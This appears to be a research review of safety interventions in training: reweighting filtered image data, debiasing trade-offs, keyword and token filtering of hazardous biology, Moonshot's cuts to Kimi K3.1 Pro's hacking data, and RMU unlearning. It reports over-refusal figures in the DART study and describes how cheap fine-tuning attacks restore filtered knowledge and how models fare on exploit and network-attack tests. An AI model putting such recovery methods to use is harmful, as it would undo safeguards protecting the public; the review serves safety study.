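OpenAI illustrates its solution with cats and dogs. The original dataset is half cats and half dogs, but the filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real images do not fall into two neat categories, so OpenAI trained a second classifier to estimate the weights. It saw equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and had to predict which dataset each came from. The weight of an image x is

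w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Applied to the cats and dogs, the calculation is:

| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unfiltered data | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the filtered data | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| P(unfiltered) | 50/(50 + 66.7) = 0.43 | 50/(50 + 33.3) = 0.60 |
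| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Share after weighting | 50% | 50% |

A dog picture counts twice as much as a cat picture, as in the simpler version.

The second classifier must not learn the filter's exact rule. If it did, it would give every remaining image the same weight, because all of them had passed the filter, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. This classifier could detect broad categories, such as dogs, without predicting which particular dog images the filter would have removed.

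OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights. On the prompts that had revealed the bias, its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. In the weighted captions, the 14% fall for "woman" shrank to 1%, and the 6% fall for "man" became a rise of 1%. (OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the opposite order, but this reading fits the earlier figures, and the technology site The Decoder read them the same way.)

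Unusually for work on bias, the method does not require a list of groups to protect. It compares two datasets and corrects whatever broad differences it finds, although people still chose the keywords used to check the result. But weighting cannot restore the variety lost with the deleted images. Giving an image a weight of 4 has much the same effect as including four copies of it, and OpenAI found in the same project that its models tended to memorise images with many near-copies. OpenAI did not report whether weighting increased memorisation or affected image quality, so it is unknown how much this correction reduces performance.

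### Word blocklists and minority text

Text filters can have a similar effect. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of English web pages from April 2019. Its makers had deleted every document that contained any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". This disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities. The same word can appear in pornography, a page about sexual health or a friendly conversation, and the filter deletes all three.

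Some later datasets filter pages by source instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that checks only web addresses, using a list of 4.6 million blocked domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual collection, bases its adult-content filter on a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools use to control internet access (*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, 2022). Such filters don't remove a page for one rude word in its text. Blocking a domain can still exclude everything a community has written there, so developers would need to compare removal rates between groups to know whether the imbalance has gone.

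### What debiasing does to other abilities

Correcting one bias can make another worse. Chand and colleagues applied four debiasing methods to ten language models, targeting one kind of bias at a time, and measured all four StereoSet categories after each of the 160 runs. The combined score for the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs. In untargeted categories, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. The researchers think this happens because models represent race, religion, gender and profession in overlapping ways.

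Only one of the four methods, BiasEdit, changes the model's weights. The others change the prompt or the model's internal signals while it runs, so the overall figures are weaker evidence about training-stage defences. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its runs, more often than the others, but its effects varied widely, and in one case the language modelling score fell by more than 20%. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also found that BiasEdit significantly lowered this score, and reports that its own unlearning method largely avoided the loss.

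Ordinary fine-tuning can harm performance much less. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found only tiny changes in reading, reasoning and truthfulness after supervised fine-tuning or training on pairs of better and worse answers. Editing the weights directly with a method called Task Vector reduced bias further but also reduced these abilities. But *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) reports noticeable losses in reasoning with one fine-tuning method and smaller ones with its own approach, which strengthens the parts of a model that respond to knowledge about bias. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), Raj, Mansouri and colleagues trained models with techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people and had the models revise their answers. At best, average bias was 2%, with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests.

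Some tests can also miss damage to a model's performance. Shrestha and Srinivasan compared their targeted training with AttenD, an older method that evens out how much attention a model pays to different groups. Both methods removed almost all gender bias from BERT-base, a small language model. Held-out loss rose by less than 5% with targeted training, but with AttenD it rose from about 0.45 to 10.8, which means the model typically gave the correct word a probability of about one in 50,000. AttenD's developers had found no serious damage on GLUE, a common set of language tasks.

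### When groups should be distinguished

Google apologised in 2024 after its Gemini model generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, use this example to argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to recognise differences between groups. They reviewed 37 earlier tests of bias and found that a model that always treated groups alike could pass 32 of them.

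Their own suite has eight tests of 2,000 questions each. In each test, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them equally. Four tests cover facts about the religious make-up of countries, the make-up of occupations, US law and grounds for asylum. The other four involve value judgements, such as which of two stereotyped assumptions is more harmful, or whether an under-represented group should get help to enter a profession.

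The suite has two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first kind of question on which the model chooses the correct group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of those answers and the cases in which the model wrongly distinguishes between groups it should treat alike. If a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and makes 200 unwarranted distinctions in the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. Guessing gives one third on both.

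In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new ones. The researchers then used four prompts from earlier work to tell three of the larger models to avoid bias, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation now said neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led the models to make them even where they should not.

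Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four value-based tests on ten models, including newer ones. They asked each question, then asked again after a debiasing instruction. Difference awareness fell in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and test. These are the scores in per cent for the three newest models, before and after:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
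|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 → 0.8 | 42.2 → 20.6 | 38.2 → 41.3 |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1 → 12.0 | 49.7 → 32.6 | 13.1 → 49.5 |
| Help to enter a profession | 76.8 → 24.8 | 29.2 → 27.4 | 11.8 → 7.2 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 → 11.6 | 62.7 → 36.5 | 55.8 → 39.1 |

The "after" figures average three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeated the question. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason as they normally would. Both studies debiased the models with instructions, so they show what happens when a model is told to be unbiased, but not how much difference awareness a particular kind of training removes.

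Zhang and colleagues think that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Difference awareness usually rose when they had models decide whether a difference mattered before answering. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on the questions about professions, eight of the ten models decided that a difference mattered at least 96% of the time, when it actually mattered half the time.

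Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found the same tendency when they asked models only whether a question called for a distinction. Llama 3 8B answered yes for 88.6% of questions, although only about half called for one. Models seem to overstate the importance of group differences when asked about them directly, but often to ignore them when answering the question itself.

Pan and colleagues then trained Llama to improve this judgement, using a stronger model's explanations of the correct decisions. After this training and a later round of repairs, its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. On 280 practical questions about medicine, law, policy and education, refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. The training took about four hours on one specialised chip, not counting the computation needed to write and check the explanations.

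As a side effect, the first round of training made the model's explanations more harmful for 435 of 1,624 test questions. For example, when explaining why a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic applicants, the model claimed that Catholics have superior moral understanding. The repairs reduced this to 119 cases. But the researchers trained the model on corrections to harmful explanations they had found in those same test questions, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

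### Which baseline is right

A bias score depends on what the tester counts as unbiased. According to US labour statistics, 8% of dental assistants are men. Shrestha and Srinivasan measure bias as the distance between the model's shares and the desired ones:

½ Σ p_true(g) ln[p_true(g) / p_model(g)]

where g stands for each gender. A model that assigns the job equally to men and women has a bias of zero if the target is equal shares, and 0.21 if the target is the real workforce. Across many professions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.0004 against equal shares and 0.123 against real ones, so it was either almost perfectly fair or clearly biased. The near-equal result may owe something to the method, which used the model's loss on a whole sentence, where one gendered word may make little difference.

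Equal shares are easy to measure, and they protect people from arbitrary discrimination. They also keep a model from presenting the current workforce as the natural order. The case for real-world shares is that a model should not give false information. Shrestha and Srinivasan mention health advice, where a patient's age or sex can change the likely diagnosis. But real shares can result from discrimination, and a model that reproduces them in every picture or story may help preserve that discrimination.

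Wang and colleagues think the right approach depends on context. They would use facts for a factual question and an explicit value for a question of fairness. When a request leaves the matter open, they suggest that the system offer several options, as some translation tools do with "he" and "she". This is the most convincing position, because no single set of demographic shares suits a labour-market question, a job application and a picture of an imaginary executive. It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to choose the values. For example, the tests count help for under-represented groups as correct, which many people would dispute. Wang and colleagues advise users to select only the tests whose values they accept.

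OpenAI avoided this dispute by using the unfiltered dataset as the baseline for its weighting. It could show that the filter no longer added much bias, but the original data's skew towards male executives remained.

### Inputs that go out of date

Wang and colleagues used religious statistics from 2010, occupational data from 2017 to 2020 and 2023, and US law as of 31 December 2024. The answer to an undated question, such as whether a profession should now recruit more Black Americans, can change with the workforce, unlike the answer to which country had more Christians in 2010. They say new labour statistics could update the recruitment questions automatically, whereas one of the researchers collected the legal cases by hand.

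Group labels also go out of date. Shrestha and Srinivasan's word pairs cover only two genders, and a count by fixed racial categories misses people who describe themselves differently. New slurs appear, and some groups reclaim old ones. The blocklist behind OSCAR's adult filter is updated two or three times a week, but a dataset filtered in 2022 still reflects that year's filtering decisions, as does any model trained on it.

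## Data cleaning: filtered biology text and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Word lists can also help keep a whole subject out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used one to train language models that know ordinary biology but little about biological weapons. They also trained an unfiltered model of the same design on the same amount of text, so the effect of the filter is unusually easy to see. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI similarly removed material about cyberattacks from part of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, but the model remained very good at hacking.

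### How the biology filter works

The researchers needed examples of the text they wanted to remove, and they got them from the WMDP team. WMDP is the proxy benchmark for dangerous knowledge, and its team had collected 24,453 scientific papers related to its biology questions and another 66,360 on general biology. The full filter has three steps.

1. Make a list of keywords. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, went through papers from the first collection and picked out scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. It then refined the list in a second round. The researchers used 15,231 of the 24,453 papers for this and kept some of the others for testing.
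2. Search every document for the keywords. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training data. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents passed at this point, and the search needs so little computation that ordinary processors can do it.
3. Classify the rest. ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, estimates the probability that a flagged document contains the unwanted kind of biology. The filter removes the document if the probability is above a chosen threshold.

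Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the classifier might have learned to recognise papers rather than hazardous content. The same knowledge can appear on the web in a lecture or a news article. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite the papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 flagged web documents. They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents in all.

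The most thorough use of this filter, with the classifier running throughout training, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. About half of the filter's operations were used to rewrite the papers, which a developer would not have to repeat for the next model.

A developer can also leave out the classifier and delete every document the keyword list flags. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

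### What the filtered models lost

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist material. Researchers call this final stage annealing or mid-training. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once so that every model's total was 550 billion tokens.

Testing them was harder than it sounds, because WMDP's biology questions are partly guessable. A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not all guess from the answer options alone. The other never shows the options together, and instead compares how probable the model finds each answer on its own. Blind guessing scores about 25% on both. These are the results in per cent:

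| Test | Unfiltered | Keyword list only | Keyword list, plus classifier in the final stage | Keyword list and classifier throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| Hazardous biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
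| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 55.4 |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden, but they still beat chance by nine or ten points when the options are shown. This may be because cleaning up the questions did not remove every shortcut to the right answer.

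The safety tax of the keyword list is about half a point on the average of the general tests. For the version in the third column it is −1.8 points, which is a gain, but nearly all of that gain comes from LAMBADA. The researchers trained only one model for each recipe, and two runs can differ by chance, so this result is weak evidence that filtering biology makes a model better at finishing passages. It is safer to conclude that any general loss was too small for these tests to detect reliably. The models were also fairly weak, scoring below 45% on MMLU, and a stronger model might have lost more.

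The researchers also tried to fill the gap with false knowledge. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers, once with errors a layperson would not notice and once with constant references to school biology. Adding these texts to the final stage of training had no convincing benefit, and further training on them often raised scores for hazardous biology. The researchers suspect even false biology made the models better at guessing.

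### How much good text a filter discards

Precision and recall measure the quality of a filter. Precision is the share of removed documents that should have been removed, and recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter caught. Raising one usually lowers the other.

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately favoured recall. The main version of their classifier used a threshold of 0.0105, so it removed even documents with an estimated chance of hazardous content only slightly above 1%. They also tried a more lenient threshold of 0.5, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the keyword list alone.

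Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 documents are actually hazardous. In the table below, the numbers of removed documents match the real filters, but the numbers of hazardous documents are invented.

| | Keyword list only | Keyword list and lenient classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 8,420 | 940 |
| Hazardous documents among them | 950 | 800 |
| Harmless documents removed | 7,470 | 140 |
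| Hazardous documents missed | 50 | 200 |
| Precision | 11% | 85% |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |

In this example, the keyword list discards 53 times as much harmless text to catch another 150 hazardous documents. That can still be sensible, because a capable model may need only a few hazardous documents to learn from. A pretraining collection has hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter that misses 200 hazardous ones in every 100,000 lets through several hundred thousand.

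The filter does not remove harmless documents at random. "Pathogen" is one of its keywords, so a page about vaccines or hospital hygiene is much more likely to contain two keywords than a page about football. A filter that removes 7.5% of harmless text overall could remove most of the harmless text about infectious disease, much as OpenAI's filter for explicit images removed more pictures of women than of men. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may have effects that standard tests miss, but expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

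### Resistance to further training

Filtering is attractive for open-weight models because it prevents them from learning the filtered material. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining tend to leave it in the weights, and attackers can usually recover it with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning their models on the papers that had defined the filter. Each attack went through the papers twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps. The filtered models regained the knowledge much more slowly than models with post-training defences, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no special biology content left the filtered models' scores for hazardous biology unchanged, but quickly undid the post-training defences. A company that adapts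 a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to remove the protection by accident.

The attack's 10,000 steps used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, estimates that one such run would cost about $50 in rented computing time.

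O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage several thousand. They think the real obstacle is the data. Judging by what WMDP cost to produce, they estimate that a good attack dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Dangerous material should also be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in their experiment. This argument is reasonable, but they did not test an attack with a cheaper, rougher dataset. If such a dataset would be enough, the protection is worth much less.

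### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtered models can still use information about hazardous biology when it is given in the prompt. The researchers used Claude to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the summaries of hazardous biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary.

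This matters because many AI systems can now search the web and put what they find into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool may gain little from having a model read it. That is true when the person needs a single fact from a summary, but less true when the model has to combine many papers in a long task. Also suppressing the topic after pretraining made the filtered models worse at using the summaries, but this effect disappeared once an attacker had fine-tuned them.

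The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could leave hazardous biology out of the training data and connect the model to a database of papers on it only for approved scientists.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The filter discards much of the good text in the example above because it accepts or rejects whole documents. Suppose a 1,000-token article about a cyclist includes 30 tokens on how doctors treated her broken hip. A filter for medicine must either discard the 970 harmless tokens or let the model learn from the other 30.

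Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages like this. GPT-2's training data was meant to be in English, but some pages quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model picked up some basic French. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, uses this example to argue for filtering single tokens.

Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The aim was to train a model that knew no medicine but still knew biology, its closest neighbour. They labelled tokens as medical or not with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal signals into recognisable features, and then trained a cheaper classifier to copy the labels. They tried two ways of using it:

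- With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but the training procedure never adjusts the weights to make them more probable. The surrounding sentences stay intact, though the model may learn something about the medical words from reading them.
- With removal, a neutral placeholder also takes the place of each medical token. The model never sees the words, but it has to learn from sentences with holes in them.

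To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then measured loss on held-out medical and biology papers. Stricter filters raised both losses, but for the same increase in medical loss, token filtering always raised biology loss less than document filtering did.

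The researchers then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the damage as a slowdown in compute. For the largest model, document filtering slowed the learning of medicine by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

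These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes, because the best size for a model grows roughly with the square root of the compute. With a slowdown of 30 times, a model with 1.8 billion weights has the medical ability of one with about 330 million. With a slowdown of 7,000 times, the equivalent is about 22 million. That is smaller than any model in the study, so the figure of 7,000 seems to be an extrapolation beyond the measurements. The advantage over document filtering is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

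The other tests gave similar results. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical examination questions, but did not get noticeably worse at biology, other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade free-form answers to common health questions. Answers from models trained with token filtering were about a tenth as likely to be correct as the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are hundreds of times larger than these.

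Token filtering also depends less on perfect labels. Rathi and Radford found that, with enough pretraining compute, a poor classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold, removing more good tokens to catch more bad ones. But medicine is a broad subject with its own vocabulary. Hazardous biology shares many words with ordinary virology, so its individual tokens may be much harder to classify.

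### Why removing toxic text can backfire

Earlier research had given developers a reason to keep some harmful text. Rathi and Radford cite a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, in which models trained on less toxic text were less toxic but harder to teach how to respond to toxic requests. Two 2025 studies, one led by Kenneth Li and the other by Maini and colleagues, reported similar results. According to O'Brien and colleagues, models from both studies were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered text, even after safety training. The proposed explanation was that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

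If that were true of all harmful material, filtering out hazardous biology could make a model less safe. But when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering learned to do so better than the unfiltered one.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these findings can be reconciled because toxicity is a tendency, while altering a virus takes precise knowledge. A model can learn to be rude or to agree to harmful requests from almost any kind of text, without knowing any particular fact. Knowledge of how to alter a virus comes from a small number of documents, and removing them from the training data leaves the model unable to help, whatever its tendencies.

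They also tested the models from Maini and colleagues and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. A few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt were enough to make them misbehave.

The distinction fits the evidence and makes sense. A model can learn to decline every question that looks medical without knowing any medicine, but it probably needs to have seen both insults and jokes to tell them apart. The distinction is still a hypothesis, because the studies used different models, data and attacks, and nobody has yet compared filtering toxic text with filtering hazardous knowledge on the same dataset. For now, developers have good reason to filter out specific technical knowledge, but should be more careful about removing all examples of bad behaviour.

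### Protein models and an $80 repair

Protein language models are among the models that most worry biosecurity researchers. They learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins rather than from human language, and are trained to predict amino acids that have been hidden. Biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein, which can help in designing a vaccine but also a more dangerous virus. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and their preferred safeguard has been to filter viral sequences out of the training data.

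Maiwald and colleagues trained such models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. They made several filtered datasets. The strictest excluded all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the mildest excluded proteins from viruses that infect humans. As with Rathi and Radford's language models, the filter had more effect on larger models. Without a filter, increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion weights improved predictions for mutations in viral proteins by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the training data contained no viral proteins, the same increase in size improved them by only 0.071. On proteins from other organisms, filtered and unfiltered models improved almost equally with size.

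The average for all viruses is misleading because, at 3 billion weights, the retroviruses, a family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the damage to the model's basic predictions. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had made predictions about mutations worse. For the family that includes influenza, the change was −0.018, or almost nothing. The unfiltered model had been best at retroviruses, so its performance there had the furthest to fall. A developer who wanted to protect against a new influenza virus would have gained very little from this filter.

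Fine-tuning the filtered models on the viral proteins the researchers had left out also restored performance almost completely. The most expensive run, for the model with 3 billion weights, took 12 to 20 hours on one specialised chip and cost about $47 to $79. By a standard estimate, it used less than half a percent as much computation as training the model. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at proteins from other organisms, but this would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

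The repair took more computation as the models grew, rising from 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million weights to 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion. Even the larger amount is trivial for an attacker who already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues' argument about expensive data is also much weaker here, because the sequences come from a public database that biologists use every day. How long a filter remains effective therefore depends largely on how hard it is to find the missing material elsewhere.

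### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and released the weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, covering hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, almost the same as the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

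Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the increase to text about computer security in the mid-training data and to some reinforcement learning tasks that were security exercises. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. Maier doesn't mention any filtering of the original pretraining data, so the model probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security from it.

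Moonshot then ran its own test of exploit writing. The model receives the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the finished program, with the usual protections switched on. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives four scores:

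| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

### What the comparisons show

The 9.5-point drop from 90.5% to 81.0% is the best measure of what the cuts achieved, because the two versions of K3.1 Pro should differ only in the security data. The share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

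Even this may overstate how much is known, because the test may consist of only 21 tasks, or a small multiple of that. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7). If there are only 21, the cuts may have made the model fail two more tasks. The standard error for the released model would then be almost nine percentage points, and the gap between the two versions could easily be chance.

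The comparison with Kimi K3 instead measures how much more capable an attacker becomes by switching from the old model to the new one. The score rose from 33.3% to 81.0%, which is far too much to be chance. Without the cuts to the security data, it would have risen by 57 points instead of 48, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the increase.

Maier reports that Moonshot did not want an open release to advance AI's hacking abilities beyond their current limits, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. With the cuts, K3.1 Pro also scored below DeepSeek's open-weight model, though perhaps by only one task. Moonshot was thus trying to avoid releasing a model that hacks better than any before it, which is a much more modest aim than making the model unable to hack.

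The biology filter took away most of what its models would have learned, while Moonshot's filter achieved little. Timing explains some of the difference, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning and Moonshot apparently started with a model that had finished pretraining. The subject probably matters even more. Writing an exploit takes some special knowledge, but mostly it takes the ability to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves and keep trying when something fails. Good programmers need the same skills, and Moonshot wanted to keep them. Filtering works best on knowledge found in only a few documents, and much of hacking doesn't depend on such knowledge.

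### What defenders lose

Security teams write exploits too. A working exploit shows that a flaw is real and urgent, which helps a team with hundreds of reported flaws decide which to repair first. Any skill the cuts removed is lost to these teams as well as to attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models help defenders, such as people who check old software that rarely gets a security review.

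The size of this loss is unknown, because the exploit test does not measure how well a model repairs flaws or finds them without a hint. The safety tax on ordinary programming is also unknown. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench, but calculating the tax would require comparing that with the score of the version without the cuts.

Attackers may also find it easier than defenders to restore the lost ability. Moonshot's test compares two models as the company trained them, and doesn't measure what happens when someone fine-tunes the released one on security material. Such material is easy to find, since public databases list known flaws and many researchers publish their exploits. Fine-tuning a model with almost three trillion weights would cost far more than the $80 repair of a protein model, but a criminal group or a government could afford it more easily than a volunteer who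 maintains a small piece of free software.

### Tests since the weights appeared

The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the released model matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated company networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026.

The numbers are small. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on one network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version of that network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither completed the attack on the most difficult network. Each successful attack cost about $42. No human defenders tried to stop the models, so a well-guarded company might be much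 harder to attack.

Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not need to trick or modify it. They tested only the released version, so they could not measure how much better the model would have been without Moonshot's cuts. Even with the cuts, it matched one of the strongest closed models of five months earlier. This is roughly consistent with Moonshot's aim of staying behind the leading closed models. But Anthropic can monitor use of Mythos 5 and block dangerous requests, which nobody can do for a model running on someone else's computer.

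### Correcting an omission

A developer has to finalise the biology filter's keyword list before training begins, so a gap in the list can be lasting. The filter's classifier only checks documents that contain at least two listed keywords. A hazardous document about a new laboratory technique can therefore enter the training data unchecked if the technique's name is not on the list, even though the classifier might have recognised the hazard from the context.

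Adding the missing word to the filter afterwards does not help a model that has already learned from the document, so the developer has to train again. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, retraining would take about 120 times as much computation as the whole filtering process. Moonshot could correct its cuts with less computation, because it made them in the later stages of training and could start again from Kimi K3.

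Removing useful data by mistake is easier to repair than leaving harmful data in, as OpenAI reasoned when it filtered the images for DALL·E 2. If a filter has removed useful pages about vaccines, the developer can fine-tune the finished model on those pages.

Some omissions are unavoidable because nobody can list a technique that scientists will publish next year. A model trained today will not have learned that technique, but a user can paste the new paper into the prompt, and a filtered model can use it as well as it uses any other text. If a filter missed hazardous material, developers can make the finished model forget it with an unlearning method such as RMU, which is cheaper than training again.

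## Unlearning: removing hazardous knowledge with RMU

Li and colleagues published the unlearning method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) in 2024, along with the WMDP questions. In their tests, it lowered scores on hazardous biology nearly to chance and scores on general knowledge by only one or two points. But it also removed most of what the models knew about ordinary virology, and later researchers found that much of the hazardous knowledge was still in the weights.

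### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces the model the developer would have had without the unwanted data. The straightforward way to do this is to delete the data and train again from scratch. *On the Limitations and Prospects of Machine Unlearning for Generative AI* writes the result as

θ* = arg min_θ E_{x ∼ D_r} [L(θ, x)]

where D_r is the training data without the forget set and L is the loss. In words, θ* is the set of weights that best predicts the remaining data. Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model instead and adjusts its weights until its outputs resemble those of θ*.

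Few developers can afford exact unlearning, because every new deletion request would require another full training run. It also requires the original dataset, which they may have lost or may no longer be allowed to use. To remove hazardous knowledge this way, they would have to find every document that teaches it, whereas approximate unlearning needs only a sample of such documents. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that the forget set for a dangerous ability need not even come from the training data.

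### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces an activation for every token, which is a list of numbers encoding the information computed about that token so far. RMU changes the model's weights so that later layers can't use the activations for hazardous text.

1. Choose a direction. The program draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and scales the list to length 1. This list, u, stays the same throughout.
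2. Push hazardous text towards it. For the tokens t in the forget set, the program calculates the forget loss, L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖². Here M_updated(t) is the token's activation at one chosen layer, and c sets how long the target is. Li and colleagues found that unusually long activations are hard for later layers to process.
3. Hold other text in place. For the tokens in the retain set, the retain loss is L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖², where M_frozen is an unchanged copy of the original model.
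4. Combine the two. The program adjusts the weights to reduce L = L_forget + α·L_retain. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

The weight α sets which loss matters more when the two conflict. Suppose one adjustment shifts the activations for hazardous and harmless text by the same amount s, and the target for hazardous text is a shift of 10. The total loss is (s − 10)² + αs², which is smallest when s = 10/(1 + α). With α = 1, both sets of activations shift by 5. With α = 9, both shift by only 1, which disturbs harmless text less but leaves more of the hazardous knowledge usable. A real model can shift the two sets by different amounts, but only to the extent that it represents the two kinds of text differently.

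Developers have to find a good α by trial and error. For CUT, an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues settled on 5,000 for one model and 7 for another.

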